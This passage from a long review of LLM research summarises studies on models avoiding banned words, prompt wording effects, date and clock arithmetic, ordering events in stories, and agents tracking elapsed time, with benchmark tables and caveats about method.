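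- **Suppressing:** the researchers find a pattern of internal values for each forbidden word and push the model away from those patterns as it writes. The prompt does not mention the forbidden words.

The table shows the share of descriptions that contained neither a forbidden word nor the target word itself.

| Method | Gemma 3 4B | gpt-oss-20b, no reasoning | gpt-oss-20b, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
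| No ban | 34.0% | 24.7% | 34.0% |
| Asking | 91.2% | 72.2% | 97.4% |
| Blocking from the start | 98.5% | 82.5% | 92.3% |
| Blocking when a word appears | 96.4% | 82.0% | 87.1% |
| Suppressing | 55.7% | not tested | not tested |

Naming the forbidden words did not backfire overall. Gemma used at least one of them in 52 percent of its descriptions when there was no ban, and in under 3 percent when asked to avoid them.

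However, descriptions were harder to guess when a model was only asked to avoid words. People identified the target from 23 percent of descriptions written under a plain request (15 of 64), 38 percent with blocking (24 of 63) and 31 percent with suppression (9 of 29). By comparison, they guessed 85 to 95 percent of descriptions written by other people. Candussio and colleagues think that a model asked to avoid words becomes too cautious and vague, while blocking forces it to find a precise alternative. The samples are small, so the differences could be due to chance. But Gemma's descriptions were also easier for a model judge to guess with blocking, which makes the explanation more plausible.

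Blocking caused other problems. When gpt-oss-20b could not reason first, it gave away the target word in 17.5 percent of descriptions if the banned words were blocked, and in 3.1 percent if the prompt asked it to avoid them. No prompt told the models to avoid the target word itself, so a gap in the instructions partly explains these failures. Blocking from the start can also remove useful words. One card banned the phrase "per la miseria", and the software blocked 2,171 tokens, including the common Italian words "per" and "la".

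Under suppression, Gemma switched out of Italian in 45 percent of the descriptions that people saw, compared with 6 percent under blocking and none under asking. Some descriptions were fluent but had nothing to do with the target. Gemma described semolina as a hard, round bump on the skin under suppression and as a small drop of salty liquid under blocking.

### Why some bans hold and others fail

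Bans on single words held up well in Vasileva's stacking tests, and also when Mittal added a second task.

The contrast with Rana's results arises partly because some banned words are harder to avoid than others. A model can easily write a short essay about renewable energy without one particular word, but "beans" is the obvious way to complete "Spill the ___". Models often broke Vasileva's ban on a letter even when it was the only constraint, which fits this explanation, since a common letter is also hard to avoid. *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* (2026) reports a similar pattern in programming. Models met more than 99 percent of the rules that matched their usual way of writing code, but clearly fewer of the rules that went against it.

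Pull is only part of the explanation, and the task matters too. Taboo cards ban the words that a description would normally use, yet Gemma still obeyed most of the time. A Taboo player has up to 30 words to describe the target another way, while Rana's model had to replace the obvious answer with a single word.

Model size alone can't explain the difference, because Gemma 3 4B is smaller than Qwen2.5-7B. Reasoning may matter more, since it raised gpt-oss-20b's compliance with a plain request from 72 to 97 percent. None of these studies varied pull, size and task together, so they can't show how much each contributes.

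### Do models endorse what they should reject?

In *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, Elkins and Chun (2026) studied a different use of "not", in judgments about what someone should do. They gave 16 models 14 moral dilemmas. In one, a repairman can't afford surgery for his daughter and could easily rob a store. The model had to agree or disagree with a proposal such as "He should rob the store" or "He should not rob the store". Two longer versions added the goal of saving the daughter. Each model answered each version 30 times, for about 27,000 decisions.

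Elkins and Chun counted both agreement with "should" and disagreement with "should not" as endorsement of the action:

| Proposal | Four small open models | Eight US commercial models | Four Chinese models |
|---|---|---|---|
| He should do it | 24% | 25% | 37% |
| He should not do it | 77% | 34% | 21% |
| He should not pursue the goal if it means doing it | 100% | 57% | 44% |

The small models were Llama 3.2 1B, Gemma 3 4B, Granite 3.3 2B and Phi-4-mini. They agreed with "should" 24 percent of the time and with "should not" 23 percent of the time, so they mostly disagreed with both. This explains their jump from 24 to 77 percent more simply than widespread support for theft and other prohibited acts would. A model that answers "disagree" to any proposal about robbery would get a similar score.

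Human reviewers checked 198 responses and found that 39 of the 102 counted as endorsements were not genuine. In 25 of those 39, the model's written reasoning opposed the action. By the reviewers' labels, estimated support across the models was 34 percent for "should" and 26 percent for "should not", so adding a simple "not" did not increase support. The models had to give their decision before their reasoning, and the prompt did not explain what "agree" referred to, which probably made such contradictions more common.

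The inconsistency is still real, because each model's answers varied with the wording by more than chance would explain. Grok 4.1 was less than half as sensitive to wording with reasoning on as with it off. *Syntactic Framing Fragility* (2026), a companion study of 23 models, reports that some models endorsed actions 80 to 97 percent of the time when the proposal said "should not". It uses the same counting method, so these figures need the same caution. Elkins and Chun stress that their tests measure stated opinions, not whether models obey instructions.

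### Does positive wording work better?

*A Tutorial on Prompt Engineering* (2026) gives the common advice to say what you want first and keep prohibitions for firm limits, such as not inventing citations. For example, it replaces "Do not make the answer verbose" with a request for three bullets of under twenty words each. The new version is also much more specific, so a better answer would not show that removing "not" helped.

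Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, changed only the wording of a requirement. They tested 13 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with reasoning off, on 100 short tasks. The table gives the averages for 11 of them because the main analysis left out the two Gemini models. *N* is a number from 5 to 12.

| Instruction | Answers with exactly *N* words |
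|---|---|
| Do not fail to answer using exactly *N* words. | 50.1% |
| Answer using exactly *N* words. | 49.5% |
| Avoid giving an answer that is not exactly *N* words. | 46.9% |
| Do not use more or fewer than *N* words. | 39.0% |
| Avoid using any number of words other than *N*. | 28.9% |

Negative wording often hurt, but two of the three best instructions are negative. All three contain the plain phrase "exactly *N* words". Positive wording could also do badly. In a test with nine of the models, the plain instruction succeeded 54.9 percent of the time, while "The total number of words in your answer should be exactly *N*" succeeded 36.7 percent of the time, slightly better than the worst "avoid" wording at 33.8 percent.

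The effect also depends on the requirement. When an answer had to include a keyword exactly once, success fell from 77 percent with positive wording to 55 percent with "do not" and 44 percent with "avoid". In most of the extra failures, the answer left the keyword out, as if the instruction had banned it. But when the answer had to be strict JSON, the "avoid" wording had the highest success rate, at 21 percent, compared with 13 percent for positive wording.

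Wording can matter in longer work as well. In *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?* (2026), Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues added one rule to the instruction files of 86 programming tasks. They worded it either as a positive instruction to add a certain comment to every Python function the agent wrote or changed, or as a negative instruction never to write or change a function without that comment.

| Model | Positive rule followed | Negative rule followed |
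|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 78.0% | 70.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 71.6% | 17.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 6.7% | 0.4% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 1.3% | 0.0% |

The difference was not statistically significant for Claude Opus 5 but was very large for Claude Sonnet 5. Tsuchida and colleagues tested only one sentence of each kind, and "never... without" is a double negative that amounts to an instruction to do something. The result is a good reason to state a requirement directly, but it is weak evidence about true bans, such as not deleting a file.

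Telling a model what to do instead can help even when the goal is to prevent something. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026) reports tests in which models played a person with a particular trait, such as frugality, and had to keep it from influencing unrelated answers. A bare prohibition worked in 5 of 18 cases, while an instruction that gave the model a default to follow instead worked in 14. This suggests that the benefit came from the alternative and not just from removing "not".

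A sensible prompt for the kettle reply would therefore tell the model to write about the replacement and its delivery date, and keep "Do not mention refunds" as a firm limit. None of these experiments tested whether the positive instruction alone would work better.

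## Calculating with dates and putting events in order

The kettle reply had to state the date ten business days after a Friday. The calendar and the rule together allow only one answer. Other requests give a model a text and ask which event came first, or which events overlapped. If the text contains no dates, the model has to work out the order from words such as "while", "until" and "had already". Test suites often call both tasks temporal reasoning, but they may draw on different abilities. Neither task tests whether a model knows how much time has passed while it works.

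### When the clock skips an hour

Adding minutes to a clock time usually works like ordinary addition. But in New York on Sunday 8 March 2026, the clocks went from 02:00 straight to 03:00. Suppose that a backup started at 01:30 that night and took 90 minutes. Ordinary addition gives 03:00, but the backup ended at 04:00. A safe method is to go through UTC, the international reference time, which has no summer time:

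1. At 01:30, New York was five hours behind UTC, so the backup started at 06:30 UTC.
2. Ninety minutes later, it was 08:00 UTC.
3. By then New York was only four hours behind, so the local time was 04:00.

In autumn the opposite happens. On 1 November 2026 the clocks went back from 02:00 to 01:00, so 01:30 came twice, an hour apart.

*When 1+1 ≠ 2* (2026) presents CivilTime-Bench, a test suite from November 2026 for calculations like these. Its 11 types of task include both clock changes, time zones such as Kathmandu's (5 hours 45 minutes ahead of UTC), the international date line, business days, week numbers and phrases such as "the Monday after next". Every answer must take one of five forms:

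- **A date or week:** `2026-12-11` or `2026-W50`
- **A moment, with its distance from UTC:** `2026-03-08T04:00:00-04:00`
- **Two possible moments,** when the clock shows the same time twice: `2026-11-01T01:30:00-04:00||2026-11-01T01:30:00-05:00`
- **A period:** `2026-03-08T01:30:00-05:00..2026-03-08T04:00:00-04:00`
- **The word** `ABSTAIN`, when the stated rules allow no valid answer, as they may for 02:30 on the night when the clocks skipped it

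A parser first extracts the answer from any surrounding text and standardizes its notation, for example by adding missing seconds. It then checks separately whether the result has one of the five forms and whether it is correct. A reply of `2026-03-08T03:00:00-04:00` to the backup question would pass on format but fail on correctness, with no partial credit for being only an hour off.

The researchers tested seven small models and no frontier model. The table shows results for the more realistic of the suite's two sets, which has 500 questions that GPT-5 Pro wrote and three people checked. The longer prompt explained the answer forms and the clock rules.

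| Model | Correct, short prompt | Correct, longer prompt | Valid format, longer prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 73.2% | 73.0% | 95.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 57.8% | 63.0% | 99.4% |
| Phi-4 14B | 28.0% | 45.0% | 100.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 12.0% | 30.2% | 100.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0% | 28.8% | 99.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 17.0% | 20.8% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 10.2% | 13.2% | 64.2% |

With the longer prompt, Gemma 2 always produced a valid format, but more than two thirds of its answers were wrong. Scoring format and correctness separately is therefore useful, because a single score would not show whether a model had trouble with the calendar or the notation. Llama scored zero for a different reason. It is a base model that was not trained to follow instructions, and it mostly repeated the short prompt.

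GPT-5-nano did well on several types of task but struggled with skipped hours. Where the system allowed it, the researchers limited output to 128 tokens, which leaves little room for working through UTC step by step, so the scores may understate what these models could do with a higher limit.

Among the answers collected from GPT-5-nano, about 80 percent were right with two worked examples in the prompt and 82 percent with eight. The model's overall score fell from 76.6 to 67.8 percent because more answers were missing from the runs with more examples, and the scoring counts a missing answer as wrong.

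### Training on generated questions

The suite's other set consists of questions that a program generated, with 60,011 for training and 10,000 for testing. Training on them raised scores a great deal on the generated test questions and much less on the realistic ones:

| Model after training | Generated questions | Realistic questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.6% | 39.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 81.4% | 45.2% |
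| Phi-4 14B | 74.6% | 36.6% |

Only Mistral clearly gained from training on the realistic questions. Phi-4 did better without training, scoring 45.0 percent with the longer prompt, and Llama did slightly better without it, scoring 42.2 percent when given eight examples.

A difference in answer format may explain a little of the drop. The correct answer to a generated question about week numbers is a label such as `2026-W50`, while the correct answer to a realistic one is a date. But only 25 of the 500 realistic questions are about week numbers, so the format accounts for at most five percentage points of a drop that ranged from 36 to 47. The models seem to have learned how the generator phrases questions more than they learned the rules of the calendar.

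In 964 of the generated set's 1,134 questions about ambiguous clock times, the stored answer lists the same moment twice, and the scorer accepts an answer that gives it only once. These questions therefore can't test whether a model noticed the ambiguity.

### Do tokens explain the errors?

Models might miscalculate dates because they receive them as tokens, which are pieces of text, rather than as a year, a month and a day. Gemma 3's tokeniser, the program that cuts its text into tokens, splits "2034" into four digits. In "Oktoba 10, 2034", a date in the West African language Hausa, it also splits the month into "O", "kt" and "oba".

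Bhatia, Isa and colleagues tested this idea in *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (March 2026). They took 750 English questions about date arithmetic, time zones and the order of events, translated them into German, Chinese, Arabic and Hausa, and wrote the dates in four ways per language. The 20 models were mostly small or older, with GPT-4o among the strongest, and had to answer directly. The researchers also calculated a fragmentation score between 0 and 1 for every date. The score rises when the tokeniser splits a year or a month, loses a separator or produces many more pieces than the date has parts.

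More fragmentation was associated with lower accuracy on date arithmetic in Hausa (a correlation of −0.97) and Arabic (−0.89), but hardly at all in English (−0.17). An analysis of 285,000 answers that allowed for differences between models and between questions showed the same pattern. In English, German and Chinese, a better predictor of accuracy than fragmentation was how well a simple linear formula could recover dates from a model's internal values. Bhatia and colleagues conclude that tokenisation limits accuracy in languages with little training data, while in the others the main limit is how a model represents time.

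Fragmentation can't be the reason that models do worse in Hausa than in English, because every tokeniser listed in the study fragments ordinary calendar dates more in English. Llama 3's fragmentation scores are 0.34 for English and 0.12 for Hausa, yet Llama 3.1 8B answered 66.7 percent of the English questions correctly and 41.3 percent of the Hausa ones. A simpler explanation is that the models were trained on far less Hausa, since the web collection that the researchers use as a guide contains 300 gigabytes of English and 0.3 of Hausa. Fragmentation may still matter within Hausa, but the researchers didn't test this by changing a tokeniser.

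Rewriting a date to suit the tokeniser is therefore unlikely to help much in an English prompt. ISO dates such as 2026-12-11 are still worth using, because a reader can't confuse the day with the month.

### Looking up dates and running code

Some date questions also depend on facts. Here is a puzzle in the style of a January 2026 test suite called Time Puzzles:

> The date is in the year of the first Moon landing. It is a Sunday in July. It is after the 15th. Which dates fit?

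The year is 1969, and the answer is 20 and 27 July. In *Measuring Iterative Temporal Reasoning with Time Puzzles*, Wang and Dong (2026) generated 600 such puzzles, each with one to six solutions. A model has to give every date that fits and no others. Wang and Dong also made a second version of the puzzles that replaces the facts with explicit dates, so the first clue above would read "The date is in 1969".

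| Model, without tools | Original puzzles | Dates spelled out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.3% | 84.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 35.2% | 63.0% |
| GPT-5-nano | 15.8% | 60.2% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 9.3% | 41.8% |

About two thirds of GPT-5's failures disappeared when it no longer had to supply the facts. It can't have lacked all of those facts, because the events were easy to find and dated from 2023 or earlier. As with the scientists in TrapQA, recalling a fact and using it in the same answer was harder than using one stated in the prompt. Rewriting the puzzles may also have removed some calendar work, for instance by replacing a Chinese zodiac year with a list of years. One researcher tried 30 of the original puzzles with a web browser and solved about 80 percent.

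Web search raised accuracy, but models were nearly always even more accurate when the prompt spelled out the dates. A code interpreter, which lets a model write and run small programs, did not make up the difference. It lowered GPT-5's accuracy on the original puzzles, with or without web search, and helped GPT-4.1 only when combined with search. A program can list the Sundays in July 1969, but the model first has to work out that 1969 is the right year.

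GPT-5 came out in 2025, so these results don't show how the frontier models of late 2026 handle dates. Newer models gained far more from running code in *Era by Eon* (September 2026), but that benchmark asks questions about a company and isn't specifically a test of dates. On 27 questions with computable answers, GPT-6 Astra got 16 more right when it could run code, and GPT-5.6 Sol got 21 more. The versions with and without code ran in different agent programs, and each model tried each question once, so code may not account for the whole gain.

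Code is well suited to the backup question because every fact is in the prompt, but it still has to handle the clock change. Python's standard date library ignores the skipped hour unless the program converts to UTC first. A program that simply adds 90 minutes to 01:30 New York time therefore gets 03:00, the same wrong answer a model gets by adding the times without code.

### Thirteen ways to relate two events

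Ordering tasks need a precise vocabulary, because "before" and "after" can't describe events that overlap. In 1983 the computer scientist James Allen listed every way in which two events can relate if each has a start and a later end. Suppose that a customer is at home from 10:00 to 12:00 and a courier is working nearby:

| Courier's working time | Courier's time relative to the customer's | The reverse relation |
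|---|---|---|
| 08:00–09:00 | before | after |
| 09:00–10:00 | meets | met by |
| 09:00–11:00 | overlaps | overlapped by |
| 10:00–11:00 | starts | started by |
| 10:30–11:30 | during | contains |
| 11:00–12:00 | finishes | finished by |
| 10:00–12:00 | equals | equals |

Six relations with a separate reverse, plus "equals", make 13.

Two known relations can imply a third. If A meets B and B meets C, then A is before C, because B takes up the time between them. Other combinations allow several possibilities. If A overlaps B and B overlaps C, then A may be before C, meet it or overlap it. A program can work through such chains exactly, which makes Allen's relations convenient for test builders.

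### Putting a whole story in order

For *Evaluating Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (October 2026), Sakhawat, Sadab and colleagues asked five models to identify the temporal relation between every pair of events in a story. They wrote 360 English stories, typically about 240 words long with 17 events, and labelled each pair with one of the 13 relations. Few of the stories mention a date.

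The model had to return a table with one row and one column per event, so 17 events gave 272 relations. Each pair of events appears twice, once in each direction. The researchers scored one half of the table and used the other half to check whether the model's answers were consistent. All the models except Mistral Nemo used a medium reasoning setting.

| Model | Pairs answered | Correct, of all pairs | Correct, of answered pairs |
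|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 60.0% | 45.2% | 75.3% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 48.1% | 35.0% | 72.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 57.7% | 32.8% | 56.9% |
| Qwen3.7 Flash | 34.5% | 20.2% | 58.5% |
| Mistral Nemo | 2.4% | 0.1% | 4.9% |

Answering "before" every time would have been right for 60.7 percent of pairs, more than any model got right, but this comparison is misleading. If a row had one symbol too many or too few, the parser discarded the whole row because it could not match symbols to events. Among DeepSeek's malformed rows, 77.5 percent were off by exactly one symbol.

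The researchers then wrote a more tolerant parser. Suppose that a row should contain five relations but has six symbols, where `<` means "before" and `>` means "after":

> < < < < > >

One symbol is extra. Whichever it is, the first three relations are "before" and the last is "after", so only the fourth is uncertain. The parser keeps the certain relations and fills gaps from the other half of the table where it can. This raised the share of pairs with an answer from 60 to 84 percent for DeepSeek and from 48 to 87 percent for GPT-6 Luna. DeepSeek's overall accuracy rose to about 63 percent, which is within the margin of error of always answering "before". The recovered answers were as accurate as the others, so the tolerant parser was not just adding guesses.

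Most of the lost rows came from long stories. Under the strict parser, DeepSeek, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini answered at least 96.8 percent of pairs in stories with 8 to 15 events, but 10 to 34 percent in stories with more than 40. Asking about one pair at a time would avoid this problem but would require many more prompts.

### Overlaps, flashbacks and consistent mistakes

Parsing doesn't explain all the errors. Sakhawat and colleagues report an F1 score for each relation. The score runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a model finds most cases of the relation and seldom reports it wrongly. DeepSeek scored 0.65 for "before" and about 0.4 for "during" and "contains". No model scored above 0.07 for "overlaps" or "overlapped by". Together, those two relations make up only 2.5 percent of the pairs, so the exact scores are uncertain, but every model was weak on them.

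Flashbacks were also hard. For example, in "The replacement arrived on Friday. The shop had ordered it on Monday," the arrival comes first in the text although it happened second, and it will usually come first in the prompt's list of events too. When both the story and the list reversed the true order, accuracy on answered pairs was 71 percent for GPT-6 Luna and 74 percent for DeepSeek, which scored 91 to 92 percent otherwise. Gemini's accuracy fell to between 23 and 38 percent whenever the list was in the wrong order, regardless of the order in the story, so it may have relied on the list. It is therefore safer to shuffle a list of events before giving it to a model to sort.

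DeepSeek's answers matched for 99.7 percent of the pairs of events it answered in both directions, as when A is before B and B is after A, but a quarter of its answers were wrong. The researchers also used a program to find a consistent timeline that kept as many of a model's answers as possible. This changed DeepSeek's accuracy on answered pairs by less than 0.1 percentage points. A model that misreads a flashback can still produce a consistent timeline that includes the mistake, so checking for contradictions will miss it.

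According to Sakhawat and colleagues, the models' errors come mostly from failing to read relations from the text, and seldom from failing to combine relations they have read correctly. When DeepSeek made an error on events two or more sentences apart, it had correctly labelled two other pairs that together imply the right answer only 4.4 percent of the time. This figure is too low because it counts missing answers as errors, and a missing row also removes the other relations. About 27 percent of DeepSeek's errors were wrong answers rather than missing ones. Even if that 4.4 percent consisted entirely of wrong answers, it would be only about a sixth of all the wrong answers, so the conclusion probably holds.

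The answer key is less reliable for "meets". It contains contradictions in 32 stories, all of the form "A meets B, B meets C, A meets C", which is impossible. Merging "meets" into "before" changed neither the ranking nor the conclusions. The researchers didn't measure how often people agree on the labels, so a perfect score may be impossible for anyone.

### What makes an ordering problem harder

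A story mixes reading with logic. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Temporal Reasoning Benchmarking Framework for LRMs*, removed most of the reading. Their program, TRACE, from July 2026, states facts such as "A after C, B during C" and asks about a pair whose relation follows from them. It sets the difficulty with a formula:

difficulty = *n*^1.75 × average weight of the stated relations

Here *n* is the number of events. The weights range from 0.8 for "equals" to 2.0 for "overlaps" and "during", with "before" at 1.0. Difficulty ranges from about 10 at the easiest level, with three events and two facts, to 185 at the hardest, with 16 events and about 60 facts.

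Eight reasoning models answered 200 questions at each of six difficulty levels without tools, and a program checked the steps they were required to list. GPT-5-mini gave a right answer with entirely valid steps 93.5 percent of the time at the easiest level and 72.5 percent at the hardest. At the hardest level, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 75.5 percent of the time, and a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 did so 29.5 percent of the time.

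The better models gave more right answers than these figures suggest, because the figures leave out right answers with at least one invalid step. Zhou and colleagues call these "spurious guessing" and report them separately. With them included, GPT-5-mini got 87.5 percent of answers right at the hardest level and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 97.5 percent. Some of the invalid steps may not have been guesses. A step counts as valid only if it names exactly the relations that the facts leave open, so a true but less precise step fails. Zhou and colleagues also count one GPT-5-mini step as a hallucination because it said "Cs" was less than "Gs". The step broke the required notation but could have been true, since the prompt itself uses "As" for the start of event A.

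However, yes-or-no questions are easier to get right by guessing. The program writes 13 candidate questions for every pair, and the correct answer to 12 of them is "no".

DeepSeek-R1's score fell to 60.5 percent for a different reason. At the hardest level, 74 of its 200 responses ran past the 8,192-token limit. It finished the other 126 and answered 125 of them correctly. The drop therefore came mostly from the limit on output length, much as in Vasileva's test of stacked constraints, and hardly at all from errors in R1's logic.

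Across the six levels, accuracy fell steadily as the difficulty score rose, with an average correlation of −0.96. This supports only the half of the formula in which more events and facts make a problem harder. The number of events grew from 3 to 16, but the average weight stayed between about 1.4 and 1.5, so the experiment didn't test whether "overlaps" is harder than "before".

*Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) varied one feature at a time in tests from May 2026. Each item pairs a log of random events, such as seeing a red oval next to a deer, with a rule. The simple rule, written in a notation called linear temporal logic, is ◇(A ∧ ○◇B), which means that A happens at some point and B happens later. A more complex rule nests several such conditions. The model has to decide whether the log satisfies the rule. Half of the logs do, so guessing scores 50 percent.

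With the simple rule, smaller models began to fail when A and B were about ten steps apart, and their accuracy fell almost to chance as the gap grew towards 1,000. They also got worse when they had to judge more rules at once, up to 20, and when each step described more things. The frontier models of the time stayed accurate on the simple rule, but with the complex rule their accuracy also fell in all three experiments.

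A program can evaluate these rules without error if it knows what happened at each step. Alamdari and colleagues therefore recommend having a language model identify the events and a program check their order. This suits a log in which every entry has a step number. It would help much less with the stories, because the model would give the program the flashback in the wrong order.

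## Keeping track of how much time has passed

Suppose the customer with the broken kettle returns to the same chat on Monday 14 December and asks, "What should I do now?" According to the conversation so far, a replacement will arrive by 11 December and a courier will collect the old kettle. A good reply would ask whether the replacement came. To write it, the model has to identify today's date, work out that the delivery date has passed and change its advice. It can fail at any of these steps, and date arithmetic helps only with the second.

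A model can't sense today's date. Siavoshian, Ramadan and colleagues (2026) point out in *ChronoState* that a token's position in a text doesn't measure clock time. Without a timestamp, two messages look the same to the model whether a minute or a month separates them. A model can't observe its own speed either. Garikaparthi (2026) notes in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* that writing 200 tokens of code might take 4 seconds on one machine and 20 on another. GPT-4o, an older model, estimated 42 seconds for tasks that had taken it 8.

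The surrounding software therefore has to supply the time. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the Claude apps use a system prompt to give the model the current date at the start of every conversation, but that prompt does not apply to the developer API. A date given only at the start can become outdated if the user comes back weeks later. Software can instead timestamp every message or let the model call a clock tool.

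### Deciding whether to look again

*Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar et al., 2025) tests whether models take such delays into account. Its test suite, TicToc, covers 76 scenarios, from share prices to airport codes, in which an agent has already looked something up with a tool. Each of the 1,864 conversations ends with a question that the agent can answer from the earlier result or by calling a tool again. Every conversation has three versions that differ only in the delay before this question. The delays are around three seconds, three minutes and three hours for fast-changing information, and around three minutes, three days and three months for slow-changing information.

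For each version, at least five people judged whether the agent should look again. Cheng and colleagues kept only the 3,016 versions where the judgements clearly favoured one option.

An agent can make two opposite mistakes. Suppose that a garden assistant measures the soil around a plant and finds it wet. If the user asks about watering four days later and the assistant answers from the old reading, it relies on stale information. An assistant that looks up the radius of the Earth a second time is checking needlessly. The score gives both mistakes equal weight:

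score = ½ × (share of "look again" cases in which the model calls a tool + share of "answer directly" cases in which it doesn't)

A model that always looks again gets all of one group right and none of the other, so it scores 50 percent, the same as random guessing.

Without timestamps, the best of 18 models scored just above 55 percent. This is unsurprising, because a model can't tell the three versions of a conversation apart. Even with a timestamp on every message, no model scored above 65 percent. The timestamps made most models call tools more often, including when people thought a call was unnecessary.

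Most models did no better when the prompt also stated the delay, as in "2 minutes passed", and the rest gained at most 4 percentage points, so subtracting one timestamp from another was not the main difficulty. Many models may not have considered the delay. Fewer than 4 percent of the reasoning traces from the Qwen3 models contained a timestamp. Models also called tools more often in longer conversations even when delays were similar, which suggests that they used the number of turns as a rough sign of how much time had passed.

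The comparison with people is a little unfair, because the survey highlighted the delay and told people to weigh it against how quickly the information changes. The models received no such advice in the main test. A short reminder about elapsed time had little effect. A longer prompt with worked examples substantially raised the scores of o3 and o4-mini, two reasoning models from 2025, but did little for most others. Training helped much more. After training on 50 scenarios, five small open models improved greatly on the other 26, so models can learn the skill.

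### Preparing for an appointment that has passed

In *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied users who return to a conversation after a scheduled event. In one example, a user talks to an assistant on 1 March about a health check scheduled for 6 May. The assistant's notes include how to prepare and the user's plan to rest tonight and continue tomorrow. The user later returns and asks only how to plan the evening. The notes don't record whether the health check took place.

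The researchers collected 940 responses from five models that they reached through an online service. They supplied the date in five ways. The table shows how often the models still treated the event as upcoming when the user returned 30 or 120 days after it. The last row covers only the 30-day delay.

| How the model could get the date | Event treated as upcoming |
|---|---|
| It could call a clock | 73 of 124 (59%) |
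| The user's message included the current date | 32 of 132 (24%) |
| The conversation already contained a clock reading | 48 of 188 (26%) |
| A note gave both dates and said that the event had passed | 0 of 189 |
| The user asked for advice as of a named date | 0 of 69 |

Four of the models showed their reasoning. The researchers examined 346 responses from these four in which the model had the current date but no note comparing it with the event. In 342 of the responses (99 percent), the reasoning included the fact that the event's date had passed. In 116 (34 percent), the reasoning included this fact but the answer still advised the user to prepare.

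DeepSeek-V4-Flash did this with the health check. When the user returned on 5 June, the model called the clock, and its reasoning stated that 6 May was a month ago. It then told the user to write down the appointment details, check the clinic's location, sleep early and try again tomorrow.

DeepSeek-V4-Flash (58 of 87 responses) and Qwen3.5-397B (53 of 88) produced nearly all of these contradictions. hy3 produced five, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash produced none in 84 responses. All four models answered at least 69 of 70 direct questions about dates correctly, so weak arithmetic doesn't explain the difference.

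The fifth model, qwen3-vl-plus, had a different problem. It never called the clock when the user returned after the event, and it treated the event as upcoming in 25 of 26 responses. When the user's message included the date, it made this mistake in only 2 of 28 responses.

Stating that the event had passed probably removed the error by making that conclusion prominent when the model wrote its answer, more than by saving it a calculation. Su and colleagues argue that the models' main difficulty was working out how the two dates related, but the models' reasoning shows that they had nearly always done so. They also made no errors when the user asked for advice as of a named date, although they had to compare the dates themselves in that case too. The old notes contained a ready-made plan for "tonight" and "tomorrow", and Su and colleagues suggest that models may have applied those words to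 the day of the user's return.

A program can easily compare two dates and add such a note, but the note doesn't include what happened at the event. With the note, 54 percent of answers contained wording associated with a completed event. The count was based on vocabulary alone, so it included some careful phrases, such as a question about whether the user had attended.

The conversations were synthetic and in Chinese, and a model judge scored the answers. For 366 of 379 answers, a second judge agreed with it on whether the answer treated the event as upcoming. Scoring the answer separately from the reasoning was important because a model can recognize in its reasoning that time has passed and still tell someone to prepare for last month's appointment. *TIME* (2026) includes a related test of 77 dialogues, some with long gaps, but according to Su and colleagues it gives credit for awareness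 of time in either the reasoning or the answer, so it could pass such an answer.

### Negotiating against the clock

In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026) had two copies of a model negotiate a job offer with seven terms, including salary, holiday and start date. The copies had 240, 300 or 360 seconds to reach an agreement, but they had no clock. To imitate speech, the software deducted time for each message at a rate of 150 words per minute, a rule which was stated in the prompt.

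With GPT-5.1-chat-latest, the model behind ChatGPT when the experiments began in November 2025, the results depended heavily on how the researchers set the limit:

| Limit | Negotiations that ended in a deal |
|---|---|
| Clock time, stated once at the start | 4% |
| Clock time, with the time left shown at every turn | 32% |
| 5 to 9 turns | 98–100% |

The model could clearly negotiate, since 99 percent of negotiations ended in a deal when the limit was five turns. The clock limits were not impossibly short either. When the model saw the limit only once, its messages averaged 93 words, which took about 37 seconds at the simulated speaking rate, so even 240 seconds left room for about six of them. The two kinds of limit are not perfectly comparable, though, because a model can count turns in the conversation, and a long message uses no more of a turn limit than a short one.

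Lack of information can't be the whole explanation. The model knew the speaking rate, so it could have estimated much of the elapsed time from the length of the conversation. Replacing the countdown with a repeated instruction to act with urgency led to even more deals, although this gave no information about the time left. In follow-up tests in May 2026, the researchers told three models to estimate the elapsed and remaining time before each move:

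| Model | Limit stated once | Shown time left | Told to track time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-chat-latest | 2% | 24% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 | 43% | 70% | 56% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16% | 35% | 14% |

GPT-5.1-chat-latest could evidently make a useful estimate, but it either seldom made one or seldom used it unless the prompt told it to. The same instruction did not help GPT-5-mini.

Showing the time left produced a statistically significant improvement in five of ten model configurations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made almost no deals with or without the countdown, so its results are weak evidence of how it handles time. GPT-5 generated about 1,800 tokens of reasoning per message and usually ran out of time after two or three messages. Sehgal and colleagues didn't test people, who might also do badly if they were told the deadline once and had no watch.

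### Missing information, missed inference or failure to act

These results have more than one cause. Information about the time was missing when TicToc had no timestamps, and qwen3-vl-plus failed to fetch it from the clock. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.5-397B often had the date and drew the right inference but did not act on it. The errors that remained in TicToc when the prompt stated the delay are harder to classify, because a model may have misjudged how quickly the information goes out of date or made no estimate.

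Models need to be told how much time has passed, and with training that can be enough. Siavoshian and colleagues had Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, choose actions such as refreshing expired data. It chose correctly in about 55 percent of cases without the elapsed time, and in 99 percent after training with the elapsed time in the prompt.

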